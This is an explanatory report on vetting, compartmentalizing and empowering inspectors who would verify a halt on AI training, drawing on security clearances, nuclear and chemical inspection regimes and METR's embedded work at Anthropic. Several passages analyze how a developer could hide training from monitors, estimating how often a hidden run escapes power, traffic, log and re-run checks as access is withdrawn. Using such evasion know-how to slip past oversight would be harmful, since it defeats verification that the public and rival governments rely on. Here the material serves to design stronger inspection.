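In the United States, a government agency or a contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance. The applicant fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, and gives fingerprints.

Investigators compare the form with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

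Other officials, called adjudicators, then decide whether to grant the clearance. They apply 13 guidelines covering matters such as foreign influence, money problems, drinking and past mishandling of secrets. A large debt does not automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicators consider whether someone could use it as leverage and whether the applicant was honest about it.

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular file, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the file for work, a condition known as need-to-know. An inspector who counts chips would not need to know how the developer trains its models, whatever their clearance.

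The checks continue after approval. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA ended nearly all reinvestigations in June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Computers now search records continuously for problems such as new arrests or suspicious payments and alert security staff. The staff are struggling to keep up. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports a backlog of 27,000 alerts that needed investigation, up from 9,000 three months earlier.

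### What vetting misses

A background investigation can find a criminal record, a hidden debt or a lie on the form, but it cannot predict whether the applicant will later decide to spy. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985. The Soviet Union executed at least ten people after he exposed them as Western sources. Ames passed two polygraph (lie detector) tests while he was spying. Colleagues noticed his wealth, which included a house he bought for $540,000 in cash on a salary below $70,000, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

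Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test in those years, and he searched its computer system for signs that anyone suspected him. The FBI identified him only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file on the case. Today's automated checks might have caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow, sooner because of his spending. They would probably have done less against Hanssen, who lived more modestly.

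Vetting can also fail at the start. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she worked there for 16 years before her arrest.

Stricter screening would catch more spies, but it would also reject many honest people. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A polygraph test strict enough to catch eight of them would also flag almost 1,600 honest employees. A test that flagged only about 40 honest employees would catch just two of the spies. An AI inspectorate that already had trouble finding specialists could hardly spare the honest ones that the stricter test would reject.

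Need-to-know rules can also fail if they depend on people obeying instructions. Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had a Top Secret clearance. Supervisors caught him reading intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but they left his access in place. He kept posting classified documents to an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Computer systems should therefore block an inspector's account from opening files outside the inspector's task.

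### How long clearances take

A contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency takes 20 of those days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. If a halt on training began on January 1 and contractors hired as inspectors applied that day, those who waited the average time would receive a Top Secret clearance on September 1.

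Other official figures show shorter waits, partly because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council projected that the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases across the government, which include Top Secret clearances, would take 146 days from start to finish, against a target of 75. GAO found that 86 percent of the timing data it analyzed for 2024 was inaccurate, and that much of the timing information given to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

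A new inspectorate's hires would join a long queue for security clearances. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AI may shorten the wait. DCSA, the clearance agency, uses it to make many small decisions before a person reviews the case (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but the official average waits are still measured in months.

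A national regulator could avoid much of the delay. About 80 percent of the workers for whom data exist start their jobs after a preliminary check, which averages 24 days in high-risk cases. Moving someone who already has a clearance to another part of the defense department takes about two days. The regulator could therefore borrow guards and engineers who already have clearances almost at once, and let new recruits count chips after a preliminary check.

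AI specialists would be harder to find. Noncitizens ordinarily cannot hold a US clearance, and Thiergart points out that a very large share of technical staff at American AI companies are not citizens. So inspectors who could judge training code might arrive long after those who read power meters.

### Dividing the work among three inspectors

Compartmentalization limits the damage when vetting fails. At a data center that is allowed to serve customers but not to train models, for example, one inspector could check seals and power meters. A second could receive hashes of the network traffic and see when they arrive but not what they represent. A third could read the results when a sealed machine re-runs a sample of the work. None of them would see code, weights or training data, so none could reconstruct a training method.

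Even so, the three would learn more by pooling what they know. Power use divided by the number of answers gives the energy per answer. If that figure suddenly fell by half, a competitor would know that the developer had found a much cheaper way to run its models.

Unfortunately, the same figure could expose hidden training. Suppose 500 chips draw nearly full power one night while very few hashes arrive. The first inspector sees busy chips and the second sees a quiet night, both of which are normal. The third sees only correct results, because the hidden work left no records to sample. Only someone who compared the power readings with the traffic would notice the mismatch.

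As an easy remedy, each inspector could send a supervisor a warning, without details, in any week when something looks odd. Suppose, using invented figures, that each inspector sends a warning in 10 percent of weeks without hidden training and 60 percent of weeks with it, and that the warnings are independent.

| The supervisor investigates if | Honest weeks wrongly investigated | Weeks with hidden training caught |
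|---|---|---|
| At least one inspector sends a warning | 27% | 94% |
| At least two do | 2.8% | 65% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 22% |

Without a supervisor to compare their warnings, the inspectors would have to either act on every warning, causing about 14 false alarms a year, or leave weak signs unreported. With a supervisor, they could investigate only when two warnings coincide, which would reduce false alarms to one or two a year and still catch most weeks of hidden training. The supervisor would learn almost nothing about the developer's work. Real warnings would be less independent than these figures assume, since a public holiday or a broken cooling pump could affect all three inspectors' readings.

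Warnings would not help on the night in the example, because nothing looked odd to anyone. A sealed computer could detect such a case by receiving both the power readings and the traffic counts and raising an alarm if the energy per answer left an agreed range. Agreeing on the range would reveal the developer's rough efficiency, but not each later improvement.

A person would eventually have to examine the combined evidence behind an alarm. A national regulator could give this job to two or three supervisors with clearances who never visit the site and so do not know its staff or entrances. If two rival states were involved, each would want a representative present. The representatives could read the evidence together in a locked room at the data center and leave with only a joint finding.

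Thiergart thinks extreme compartmentalization would slow the developer's own researchers too much. Inspectors can tolerate it better, since they don't have to invent anything.

### Escorts, searches and later jobs

Escorts stop inspectors from wandering or touching equipment. Accompanying two inspectors around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time escorts before holidays and sick leave. A developer could also use a shortage of escorts as an excuse for delay. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), the text of an agreement between the IAEA and 13 European Union countries, lets a country accompany inspectors only if this does not delay or impede them.

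Under a two-person rule, nobody does sensitive work alone. The US National Security Agency announced such a rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied large numbers of its files. If two people each have an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is one in 10,000. Two officers of the same intelligence service would not be independent, so an inspector from a rival state should work alongside someone from another country or from the developer.

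A ban on phones, watches and cameras keeps out most recording devices, but inspectors still need to photograph seals and write down serial numbers. If they used the developer's equipment, the developer could alter their records. Inspectors could instead bring ten identical cameras, let the developer pick nine to take apart, and use the tenth. If one camera contains a hidden transmitter, the developer will find it nine times out of ten.

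Exit searches would catch a stolen drive or document, but they could also reveal the inspectors' plans. This is one reason the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors' papers the same protection as diplomats' papers. Data center inspectors could avoid this conflict by leaving their notes on site overnight, in a safe that needs a key from each side to open.

Secure reading rooms keep the developer's documents on site. American courts already use them in patent disputes, where one company's experts may have to read a rival's source code. The experts typically read it on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room, and may print only a limited number of pages. An inspector who had to check training code could work the same way, but could still memorize a short method.

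Limits on later employment are meant to protect the secrets that inspectors remember. Some secrets would lose their value during a two-year ban on working for any AI developer, and such a ban might have prevented a case like Rohit Bansal's at Goldman Sachs. The ban would be expensive if the inspectorate paid former inspectors for its duration. If a site replaced its four inspectors every six months, eight would leave each year, and the inspectorate would be paying 16 former inspectors at any time. A private firm might not be able to impose a ban on staff in California, where many AI companies are based, because state law makes most such agreements void. The national government could write the ban into a statute instead.

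The threat of prison adds some deterrence, though perhaps not much. A US government employee who discloses a company's trade secrets faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The maximum sentence for stealing trade secrets is ten years, but Linwei Ding received less than one.

### How RUSI rates outside access

Private organizations that test AI models already need access to developers' secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of this access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They first consulted 39 experts. A rating is high if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access clearly helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table gives some of the ratings.

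| Access to | Theft of the model | Learning how to build it | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that continues after it should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Training data and methods | Not applicable | High | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Weights and other model internals, read only | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not applicable |
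| The model's answers | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The first row is closest to a resident inspector's position. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of infrastructure access revealing how to build a model as low, because such access mainly shows what hardware the developer needs. Checking training code, as the draft treaty requires, would move an inspector to the second row, where the same risk is high.

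The two high ratings in the first row concern logins and badges that still work after they should have stopped. The solution is simple, since a login can expire automatically unless someone renews it, but organizations still leave access active for too long. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that auditors found some workers at American airports kept active badges for months after notices that should have disqualified them. Rotating inspectors would make this mistake more likely, because the site would have more badges to cancel.

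The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google supported the project. The ratings cover only private evaluators, not government inspectors, and have no column for the site's physical defenses, which evaluators rarely see but a resident inspector would learn better than anything else.

### Which controls work for which employer

| Inspector's employer | Vetting the host can rely on | Likely punishment for a leak | Controls that matter most |
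|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | The host government's own clearance | Dismissal and prosecution | Clearances, compartments and limits on later jobs |
| Private audit firm | A clearance if the government sponsors one, otherwise the firm's own checks | Lawsuits and prosecution | A ban on working for competitors, and logins that expire |
| International body | The body's own checks and the host's right to refuse people | Dismissal, and prosecution only if the body waives the inspector's immunity | Escorts, reading rooms and sealed equipment |
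| Rival state | The host's right to refuse people | Expulsion | Sealed equipment, and no access to code or logins |

The host has fewer options toward the bottom of the table. A rival state would vet its inspectors for loyalty to itself. A Chinese clearance would show Washington only that Beijing trusted the inspector, which would not protect the secrets if Beijing wanted them. The developer should therefore assume that such an inspector will report everything, and admit him or her only to places where that would be tolerable.

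Employing inspectors through a joint agency might help a little. Argentina and Brazil, which had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear programs, set up a shared inspectorate in the early 1990s (IAEA 2013). Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants but answer to the same agency. An American and Chinese version could at least set common rules on secrecy, though its inspectors could still share secrets with their own governments when they went home.

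### The right to refuse an inspector

The IAEA gives each country it inspects a say over who comes, in place of an American-style background check, which it has no power to run on every country's behalf. Under the model terms it approved in 1972, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agency's head sends the country each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The country has 30 days to reply. It can object then or at any later time, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its governing board.

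Countries that have accepted the later Additional Protocol follow a simpler procedure, in which an inspector is accepted unless the country objects within three months. They also issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021).

Other rules limit what the agency may learn, share and do at a plant. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must be willing to examine especially sensitive designs on the country's own premises. It may not share what it learns with any other government, company or person, but it may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it. Inspectors may not operate a plant's equipment or give orders to its workers. Despite these rules, Iran complained in a 2021 letter to the IAEA that leaks of confidential information had been a "critical challenge" for two decades.

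The risk may also be greater for AI than the IAEA's experience suggests, because IAEA inspectors spend less time on site. The model terms limit routine inspection of a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year. Four resident inspectors who each worked 250 days a year at a data center would spend 20 times as long there.

Iran has shown how a country can use its right of refusal to weaken inspections. In September 2023, it withdrew its approval of several inspectors who knew uranium enrichment especially well. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors designated for Iran. He condemned the decision but conceded that the rules "formally permitted" it. According to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023), a diplomat in Vienna said Iran had excluded all the French and German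 inspectors from a team that already had no Americans or Britons.

An AI developer with the same right to refuse inspectors could reject anyone who had ever trained a large model. The developer could reasonably object that these inspectors are the most likely to recognize a valuable secret, but they are also the most likely to recognize hidden training. The remaining inspectors could take meter readings but could not tell when the developer's explanations made no sense.

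The right to object to an inspector later may do more harm than the right to object at the start. An inspector who reports a broken seal could lose access the next day, and other inspectors would notice. Under the IAEA's terms, the right belongs to the government, not the company that runs the plant. A developer that hires its own audit firm has a stronger veto, because it can decline to renew the contract.

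A limited veto would preserve most of the protection. Suppose the inspectorate offers a pool of 12 people, four of whom understand large-scale training, and the developer may refuse three without giving a reason. At least one expert would remain. To refuse anyone else, the developer would have to persuade a neutral panel that the person was dangerous. The federal court for northern California uses a similar rule in its model order for patent cases. A company that objects to the other side's expert must show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that person.

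While the panel considered the objection, either the inspector would keep working or the developer would switch off the chips that the inspector was checking. The inspectorate could also guarantee an equally good post at another site to any inspector a developer removes, so that inspectors would not have to stay on good terms with the developer to keep their jobs.

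## How security objections have limited inspection

A developer that has accepted an inspector can still refuse access to a room, a log or a reading. Some refusals protect real secrets, but a developer hiding forbidden training would also claim to be protecting secrets. The chemical and drug industries faced this problem before AI companies did. Chemical makers came to accept international inspection in the 1990s, after years of rehearsals and bargaining over confidentiality. Drug makers resisted it, and their fear of losing trade secrets helped lead the United States to reject biological weapons inspections in 2001.

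### Why chemical makers agreed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets inspectors into ordinary commercial plants because some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into products such as pesticides and inks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade body, advised the negotiators while they wrote the text. Several governments also held trial inspections at working plants, including one in 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. Companies could use these trials to find out which requests threatened their secrets, and ask for rules to deal with those requests.

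The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Its staff sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission can settle disputes over leaks. Even at plants that handle the more sensitive industrial chemicals, a routine inspection lasts no more than four days. When inspectors test a sample, they can set their instrument to compare the results with a library of weapons-related chemicals and hide everything else. This is a working information barrier, but checking a sample for known chemicals is much simpler than determining whether a data center has trained a model.

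Companies also had money at stake. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify it. The association lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. In the years before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year.

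The United States still made exceptions for itself in its 1998 law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The strongest tool in the treaty, a short-notice "challenge" inspection of almost any site under managed access, went unused for at least the treaty's first 25 years. The chemical record is therefore good evidence that companies can live with routine visits to declared plants, but it provides little evidence about whether a government would open a site it wanted to hide.

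### Why drug makers did not

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and from 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added them. The main American drug industry association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits, fearing theft. A drug company can spend years developing the microbe that makes its product, and a few stolen cells may be enough to grow that microbe elsewhere. Russian officials had already toured Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994, under a separate arrangement between the United States, Britain and Russia.

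The negotiators made concessions, and by 2001 the draft provided for small teams on short routine visits and gave the host much control over what they saw. In July, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The two objections are compatible, but the limits that protected companies were part of the reason the visits would have proved so little, and loosening those limits would have strengthened his second objection.

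Nobody outside the US government can say how much the drug makers' objections influenced this decision. Officials also worried about export controls and American biodefense laboratories. That September, the *New York Times* revealed that the government had been running secret biodefense projects, some of which came close to what the convention forbids. So when the government argued for protecting companies' secrets, it also had its own to protect.

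The chemical and drug industries differed partly in what an inspector has to examine. A useful stock of chemical weapons takes tons of ingredients, which inspectors can compare with a plant's records. A small amount of a dangerous microbe can grow into a large one within days, so quantities mean much less and inspectors have to look closely at strains and methods, which are the company's secrets. Chemical makers also stood to lose exports if the treaty failed, while drug makers had almost nothing to lose. Chemical makers had also practiced for inspections, but American drug makers had done little of this when the protocol reached its final form, although British officials had held practice inspections at biological sites in the 1990s and concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets.

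An AI developer resembles both the chemical makers and the drug makers. Inspectors can count its chips, like tons of chemicals, without learning how a model works. Its training methods are more like the drug maker's microbe, small enough to carry away and valuable to anyone with the right equipment. Inspectors could verify a halt using seals, meters and cables with roughly the access that chemical makers gave, but a cap on training that requires someone to read code would need the kind of access that drug makers refused.

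### METR inside Anthropic

In 2025, specialists in outside testing of AI models preferred to work on developers' premises but did not yet consider it feasible. By August 2026, staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, were working inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They stayed for eleven weeks, did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their stay is the closest thing so far to a resident inspection of an AI developer, although they worked with research data instead of chips.

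Anthropic showed METR measurements of several kinds of training, the computing power each kind used, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But the public saw much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help competing developers make faster progress.

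METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It put the plausible range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can check an analysis of test scores that gives a figure of 1.9, but not the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted it. METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

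Two earlier reviews by METR make a useful comparison.

| Review, all 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic could withhold | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage by AI models | A full internal report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Passages of its own report | Five passages, with little influence on METR's conclusions |
| October, on misaligned models | An internal report only | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
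| November, on the speed of research | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's power to withhold material was greatest in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. Redactions increased as evaluators gained more access. This is roughly what one would expect, since evaluators who see more secrets include more of them in their reports, but it means that deeper inspection may do surprisingly little for people who rely on the published version.

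Three weeks before the November assessment, Anthropic had announced narrower terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto and promised to require redactions only in categories defined beforehand. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures among these categories. Anthropic decides whether something belongs in a category, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

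The right to redact "any non-public information" in November was broader than that, perhaps because the work had begun in August, before the announcement. How much of the same evidence the company could have removed under the narrower terms probably depends on how broadly it reads "model architectures".

Anthropic compares the arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Both work on site, but a bank examiner has a legal right to the bank's records, while METR is there by invitation. This gives METR some reason not to dispute redactions if it wants to be invited again, though it has been blunt about them.

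### What the White House accord promises auditors

Other developers will soon have outside auditors too. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document that uses the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

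It originally had no dates. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

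The published commitments also specify a question for the auditor to answer, but no stated right to enter a building, interview an engineer, read a log or publish a finding. Each company can settle these matters in its own contract. A company could meet the December deadline whether it gave its auditor a desk and laptop, as METR had, or only a slide presentation.

An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls on its models work as intended. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. A developer could satisfy its auditor on both points while training at full speed. If governments later wanted the same auditors to verify a halt, they would have to negotiate access to chips, power and network traffic from scratch, and by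 then the companies would have established habits about what auditors may see.

Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence. Rules on these matters would be more important than the date the evaluators are hired.

### How four laws treat secrets

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers don't need official approval before redacting, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. They also send the state's emergency office reports of serious incidents and summaries of some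 internal risk assessments. The law exempts these from public-records requests, so state officials may know more than the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also allows redactions for trade secrets. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let the attorney general demand a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law requires. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The June version was better suited to inspectors because it set separate limits on what a company could withhold from the public and from the state.

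Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to a summary that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor has to see material that a redacted document leaves out. The Illinois audits could look more like METR's November assessment or more like an ordinary certificate, depending on how much the auditor sees and how much of that reaches anyone else.

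The European Union's AI Act relies more on a duty of secrecy than on redaction. Regulators may ask only for what they strictly need, and they must protect any trade secrets and source code they obtain. Within those limits, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, with access that may include source code. A company that refuses can be fined, and trade secrecy alone does not justify a refusal.

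The European approach is close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors see more than the public does and must keep it confidential. The American states mostly rely on published documents, which companies may redact. None of the four laws creates a resident inspector, and none was written to prove anything to a rival government. China would have little use for a California filing with the important paragraphs redacted, or for a European official's assurance that the full version was satisfactory.

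### The developers' case

Developers have a better argument for limiting inspection than commercial self-interest, and Anthropic points to it when explaining its redactions. If a published assessment shows which training methods work, every other developer can use them, including any that have not agreed to slow down. An inspection meant to slow AI development could then speed it up. During a halt, the disclosure would mainly benefit developers still training in secret. Since nobody can take back a leaked algorithm, a cautious developer would begin with narrow access and widen it slowly, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from stalling.

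Outsiders also cannot easily tell which details are sensitive. The share of computing power that a company gives to one kind of training may look unimportant, but it would show a competitor where the company has found its best results. Explaining why a figure is sensitive can give away part of the secret. METR partly accepts this point, since it found some of the November redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

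The developer also has to worry about the inspector's own security. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A small nonprofit cannot easily defend itself against states that want to steal from the developers it inspects. Giving evaluators company laptops and desks reduces the risk, because they then have less reason to keep the developer's data on their own machines.

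These security objections justify showing secrets to fewer people, in fewer places, and publishing less, but they do not justify refusing inspection. They are strongest against publication and weakest against a sealed power meter, which is very unlikely to reveal a research strategy.

### How secrecy can become a pretext

A company that had broken its promise would raise the same security objections as one that had kept it. It would also benefit from the fact that inspectors cannot judge a secret they have not seen.

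Confidentiality can hide embarrassing facts along with valuable ones, even when nobody lies. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

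The difference mattered because the company had tied an early warning threshold to the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of the time posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure about this probably would not have helped a competitor train a better model. The company gave METR the private report and let it publish the discrepancy, so the episode is not evidence of bad faith. But it shows that a confidential document can contain doubt that the public version leaves out.

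Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, objects more generally to secret evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An outside reviewer is therefore giving an opinion, and if the evidence stays secret, other scientists cannot find the mistakes in it or build standards from it. This objection is weaker for a halt on training, because whether chips are drawing power is a much more settled question than whether a model is dangerous. An inspector could publish a simple answer and keep most of the evidence private without asking for as much trust.

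Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in November but accepts them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full version. A subpoena would at least stop the company, which has the most to lose, from deciding what lawmakers may see.

### Four tests for a security objection

An objection on security grounds is, by itself, weak evidence of cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in ten is cheating, and that 90 percent of cheaters and 60 percent of honest developers object to some inspection on security grounds. An objection then raises the chance that a developer is cheating from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. Inspectors who treated every objection as a sign of guilt would usually be wrong, as American officials were about Iraq. They need to consider the kind of objection.

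In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators judged each of five redactions by its scope, the reason given for it, whether it balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether it affected any disagreement they had with the company. They found all five reasonable, though they thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. One passage that Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, a small error that only someone who had read the passage could have found.

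Judging a refusal of access is harder, because the inspector has usually not seen what is behind the door. Four questions can help.

A developer that objects to an inspection on security grounds should be able to say which asset is at risk, who could use it and how it would get out. The claim that "power readings taken a million times a second could reveal our model's architecture" is specific, and laboratory experiments support it. "Power data is sensitive" is too general, as is any objection that would apply equally to an instrument as simple as a thermometer. If the explanation would itself reveal the secret, the developer could give it to one person with a security clearance.

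**Does the developer offer a less revealing substitute?** An honest developer wants to be believed, so it has a reason to look for another way to prove the same thing. It might propose less frequent readings, a sealed computer, or having its own technician handle the equipment instead of the inspector. Suppose that 90 percent of the honest developers who object can offer a substitute that works, but only 30 percent of the cheaters who object can. In the example above, the chance that the developer is cheating falls to about 5 percent if it offers a working substitute and rises to 54 percent if it doesn't. An offer that sounds generous may not work as a substitute. For example, replacing power readings taken twice a second with hourly averages would hide nearly all training.

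A developer cannot easily argue that an inspector would expose the weights if it already gives contractors the same access. Electricians, cleaners, chip makers' technicians and the staff of a data center's landlord may walk past the same racks every week with only a badge and a signature. American drug makers were in a similar position in 2001, because Food and Drug Administration inspectors already entered their plants, but they could reply that those inspectors worked for their own government. The comparison is therefore fairly conclusive for an inspector from a national regulator and much weaker for one from a rival state, who has a stronger motive to spy than a contractor does.

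A developer that trusts its reasons for a security objection should be willing to let a neutral party rule on them, such as a judge, a technical panel or a body like the OPCW's confidentiality commission. Under Anthropic's October terms, the company makes the decision, but METR may disagree publicly, which would embarrass the company. That may be enough when the audience is the public. It would not be enough under a treaty, because a rival government would want the reading itself, not a statement that the inspector objected to losing it.

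Anthropic's November redactions do fairly well on the first two questions and poorly on the last. The company named a harm, though a general one, and gave METR's staff the full evidence instead of releasing it to everyone. The drug industry did well on the first question but badly on the second, because it opposed routine visits in principle. A developer could fail one question for innocent reasons, but failing all four gives inspectors good grounds to ask for a shutdown.

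### How a pause pledge becomes unverifiable

In a hypothetical case, a developer with 100,000 chips has promised to stop training but continue serving customers. Inspectors count the chips and plan four further checks. In this example, which uses invented figures, a hidden training run would escape the rapid power readings 50 percent of the time, the limits on network traffic 20 percent of the time, the job logs 70 percent of the time and the sampled re-running of work 10 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, the run would escape all four 0.7 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1), so the inspectors would catch it 99.3 percent of the time.

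Then the developer begins to object.

| The developer withdraws | The reason it gives | Chance of catching a hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 99.3% |
| Sampled re-running | The weights would have to enter a machine that others helped to build | 93% |
| Traffic measurements | Message sizes and timing can reveal what customers ask | 65% |
| Rapid power readings | They can expose details of a model's design | 30% |
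| Job logs | They contain the names of customers | 0% |

Every reason in the table is true, and the earlier evidence on side channels supports two of them. An honest developer might well give all four. If all four are accepted, inspectors can still count the chips and confirm that the building uses electricity, but they can't learn what the chips are doing. Nobody outside the company could then tell whether its pledge is sound.

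Withdrawing the first of the four checks loses only six percentage points, because the other three cover for it, and an inspectorate that wanted to avoid conflict would probably agree. Withdrawing the second loses another 28 points, and the third another 35. Inspectors who consider each objection separately will therefore concede too much at the start. They should ask what would be left if they accepted the new objection along with all the earlier ones.

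Weaker substitutes can preserve most of the protection, and four of them are far better than one good check with the other three refused. Suppose the developer had offered a replacement for each check: a sealed computer that analyzes the power readings, traffic totals for large groups of chips, logs with code names for customers, and re-running of a smaller sample. If a hidden run would escape these checks 55, 30, 80 and 20 percent of the time, respectively, the inspectors would still have about a 97 percent chance of catching it.

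Closing a single room to inspectors can do as much damage as everything in the table. If the developer closed one hall with 10,000 chips because a government customer used it for classified work, a cheater would train there, even if all the checks elsewhere worked perfectly. At 10^15 operations per second each, the hall's chips would reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in about 28 hours.

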